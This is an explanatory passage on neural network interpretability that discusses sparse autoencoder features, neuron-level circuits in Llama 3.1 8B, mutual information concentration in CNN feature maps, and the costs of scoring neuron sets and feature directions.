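f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

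Here σ is a function that sets most of the numbers to zero and never gives a negative result. Training keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to x while penalising the SAE for using many numbers at once. The numbers in the list are the SAE's features. Each feature has a direction in the layer, given by a column of W_dec, and researchers interpret the feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. You can bin features and score them against a target as you would neurons.

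Leask and colleagues tested whether these features are "canonical", meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They then added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already covered the same information. Others improved it, which showed that the smaller SAE had missed something.

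Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first to find out whether its features could be broken down. A feature for "Einstein" split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They attribute such combined features to the penalty on active features. Suppose each image shows a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. An SAE with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it uses two to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination and use only that one, which lowers the penalty.

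Mutual information scores therefore depend on which SAE you use. If all nine combinations are equally common, the feature for "blue" in the smaller SAE has 0.92 bits of information about whether the image is blue. In the larger SAE, the highest score is 0.20 bits, for each of the features "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle". The layer is the same, but with the larger SAE you might conclude that nothing in the layer represents blue.

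Leask and colleagues aren't sure that canonical units exist, and they recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Another 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gives evidence against a unique set of features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that SAE features have hidden redundancy and polysemanticity, the problems that SAEs were supposed to solve. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines.

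### The case for neurons

Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which the example of mixed features leaves out. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If you first mix the sums by adding and subtracting them, you get 0 and 2. ReLU leaves these unchanged, and undoing the mixing gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. So changing the axes before a nonlinear function can change what the network computes. This favors features that line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

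Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Each multilayer perceptron (MLP) block in a language model has a layer of neurons followed by a matrix of weights. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the matrix's outputs, while Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves. Each output is a mixture of many neurons, and no nonlinear function acts on it separately to favor its axis over other directions.

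They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". For each of four types of sentence, they used 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and estimated how much each neuron contributes to the preference for the right verb. The method, called RelP, multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the estimated effect of that neuron on the preference. They then kept the neurons with the largest contributions as a "circuit" and fixed all the others at their averages. If m is the strength of the preference for the right verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

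[ m(circuit only) − m(nothing) ] / [ m(whole model) − m(nothing) ]

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. About 200 neurons were enough for a faithfulness close to 1 on new sentences. Fixing those 200 and leaving the rest alone removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits made of the numbers that come out of the matrix had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons. With an older way of estimating contributions, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did, but with RelP the difference disappeared.

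Arora and colleagues also studied how the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer, and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

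These experiments show that single neurons can have a large and understandable effect in a modern language model. They don't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron that matters for verbs may do something unrelated in other text. Most of the 257 neurons in the Dallas example were left out of the six groups, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also selected neurons by their estimated effect on the output instead of by mutual information, so their success doesn't show that mutual information would also work.

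### How concentrated is information about the label?

In *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information*, Issitt, Merino and colleagues (2026) tested information scores more directly on three convolutional image classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), using photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They averaged each feature map's activations over the image, sorted the averages into 20 bins and calculated the mutual information between the binned averages and the correct label.

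The maps' shares of their layer's total score show how evenly the layer spreads its information. In VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the Gini coefficient of these shares, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes, was higher in trained networks than in networks with random weights, especially in the later layers. So was the combined share of the top 10% of maps. But the normalised entropy of the shares was only slightly lower in trained networks, so the less informative maps still had a good part of the total.

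Knocking out the highest-scoring maps in a layer lowered accuracy more than knocking out the same number of random or low-scoring ones. This held for all three networks, and also when the researchers scaled up the remaining activations to make up for the lost activity. Morcos and colleagues had found that mutual information predicted damage poorly overall in convolutional networks, but they had removed one map at a time. Removing many maps from the same layer leaves fewer redundant ones to compensate, which may explain why the scores predicted damage better here.

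The researchers also ranked VGG-16's maps by their information about a single class, and removed the top ones until they had removed a given share of the total:

| Share of the information removed | Maps removed | Loss of accuracy on that class | Loss with random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Usually 6–8 | 1.5–2% | 0.1–0.3% |
| 10% | About 14–16 | About twice as much | Minimal |
| 30% | Not stated | 7–19% for the most affected classes | 0.5–1% |

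Issitt and colleagues conclude that a small subset of maps carries "nearly all" the dependence between features and labels, but their figures support a weaker claim. If it takes 14 to 16 of the best maps to reach a tenth of the information about a class, the information is spread unevenly but is far from confined to a few maps. The shares are also hard to interpret, because adding up the scores of individual maps counts redundant information more than once and leaves out synergy. For example, two copies of the XOR answer would each have a 50% share, although either one has all the information.

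Another of their experiments suggests that a feature map means little outside its own network. They moved the highest-scoring maps from one trained network into the same positions in another with the same design but different starting weights. Accuracy fell every time, by about as much as when they moved random or low-scoring maps. The weights that take a map as input had adapted to their own network's maps.

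### What it costs to score sets and directions

If single neurons are too small a unit, you can score pairs or larger sets in the same way, treating each combination of bins as one state. The number of sets grows quickly, and so does the amount of information that appears by chance. For a layer of 100 neurons with ten bins each, scored against ten digits on 10,000 images, the bias formula for independent variables gives roughly these figures:

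| Neurons in each set | Number of sets | Combinations of bins | Information expected by chance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 100 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1,000 | 0.65 |

*Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns* measures the information that pairs of neurons share with each other, instead of the information they share with a target. It notes that larger sets would be better in principle, but uses pairs for practical reasons. In networks that had learned a shortcut, such as recognising a digit by the colour of the image instead of its shape, more pairs of neurons shared a lot of information. Pairs can reveal this sort of uniformity, but not a property that depends on whether an odd number of three neurons are on, because any two of those neurons have 0 bits of information about it.

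A feature direction is easier to score than a set of neurons because it gives one number per input, however many neurons it combines. You can bin that number and count as you would for a single neuron. Finding the direction is harder, since a layer has infinitely many. For a named property, you can train a linear probe and use its weights as the direction. As with any probe, you have to score the direction on new images, because if the layer has more neurons than you have images, some direction will fit practically any labels.

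An SAE needs no labels, but you have to train one for each layer you study, and its features omit whatever it fails to reconstruct. SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so their scores are small. A feature that is active for one input in 1,000 can have at most 0.011 bits of information about anything, so a ranking in bits favours common features over rare ones. Sensitivity, which divides each score by the property's entropy, gives a fairer comparison.

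Directions also allow more precise knockouts. In the layer with the sum and difference neurons, setting the sum neuron to zero damages f₁ and f₂ equally. If you instead subtract half the total of the two activations from each neuron, the neurons become f₂ and −f₂, which removes f₁ completely and leaves f₂ intact. You can then test, without disturbing f₂, whether the network uses f₁. No knockout of a single neuron in that layer allows this.
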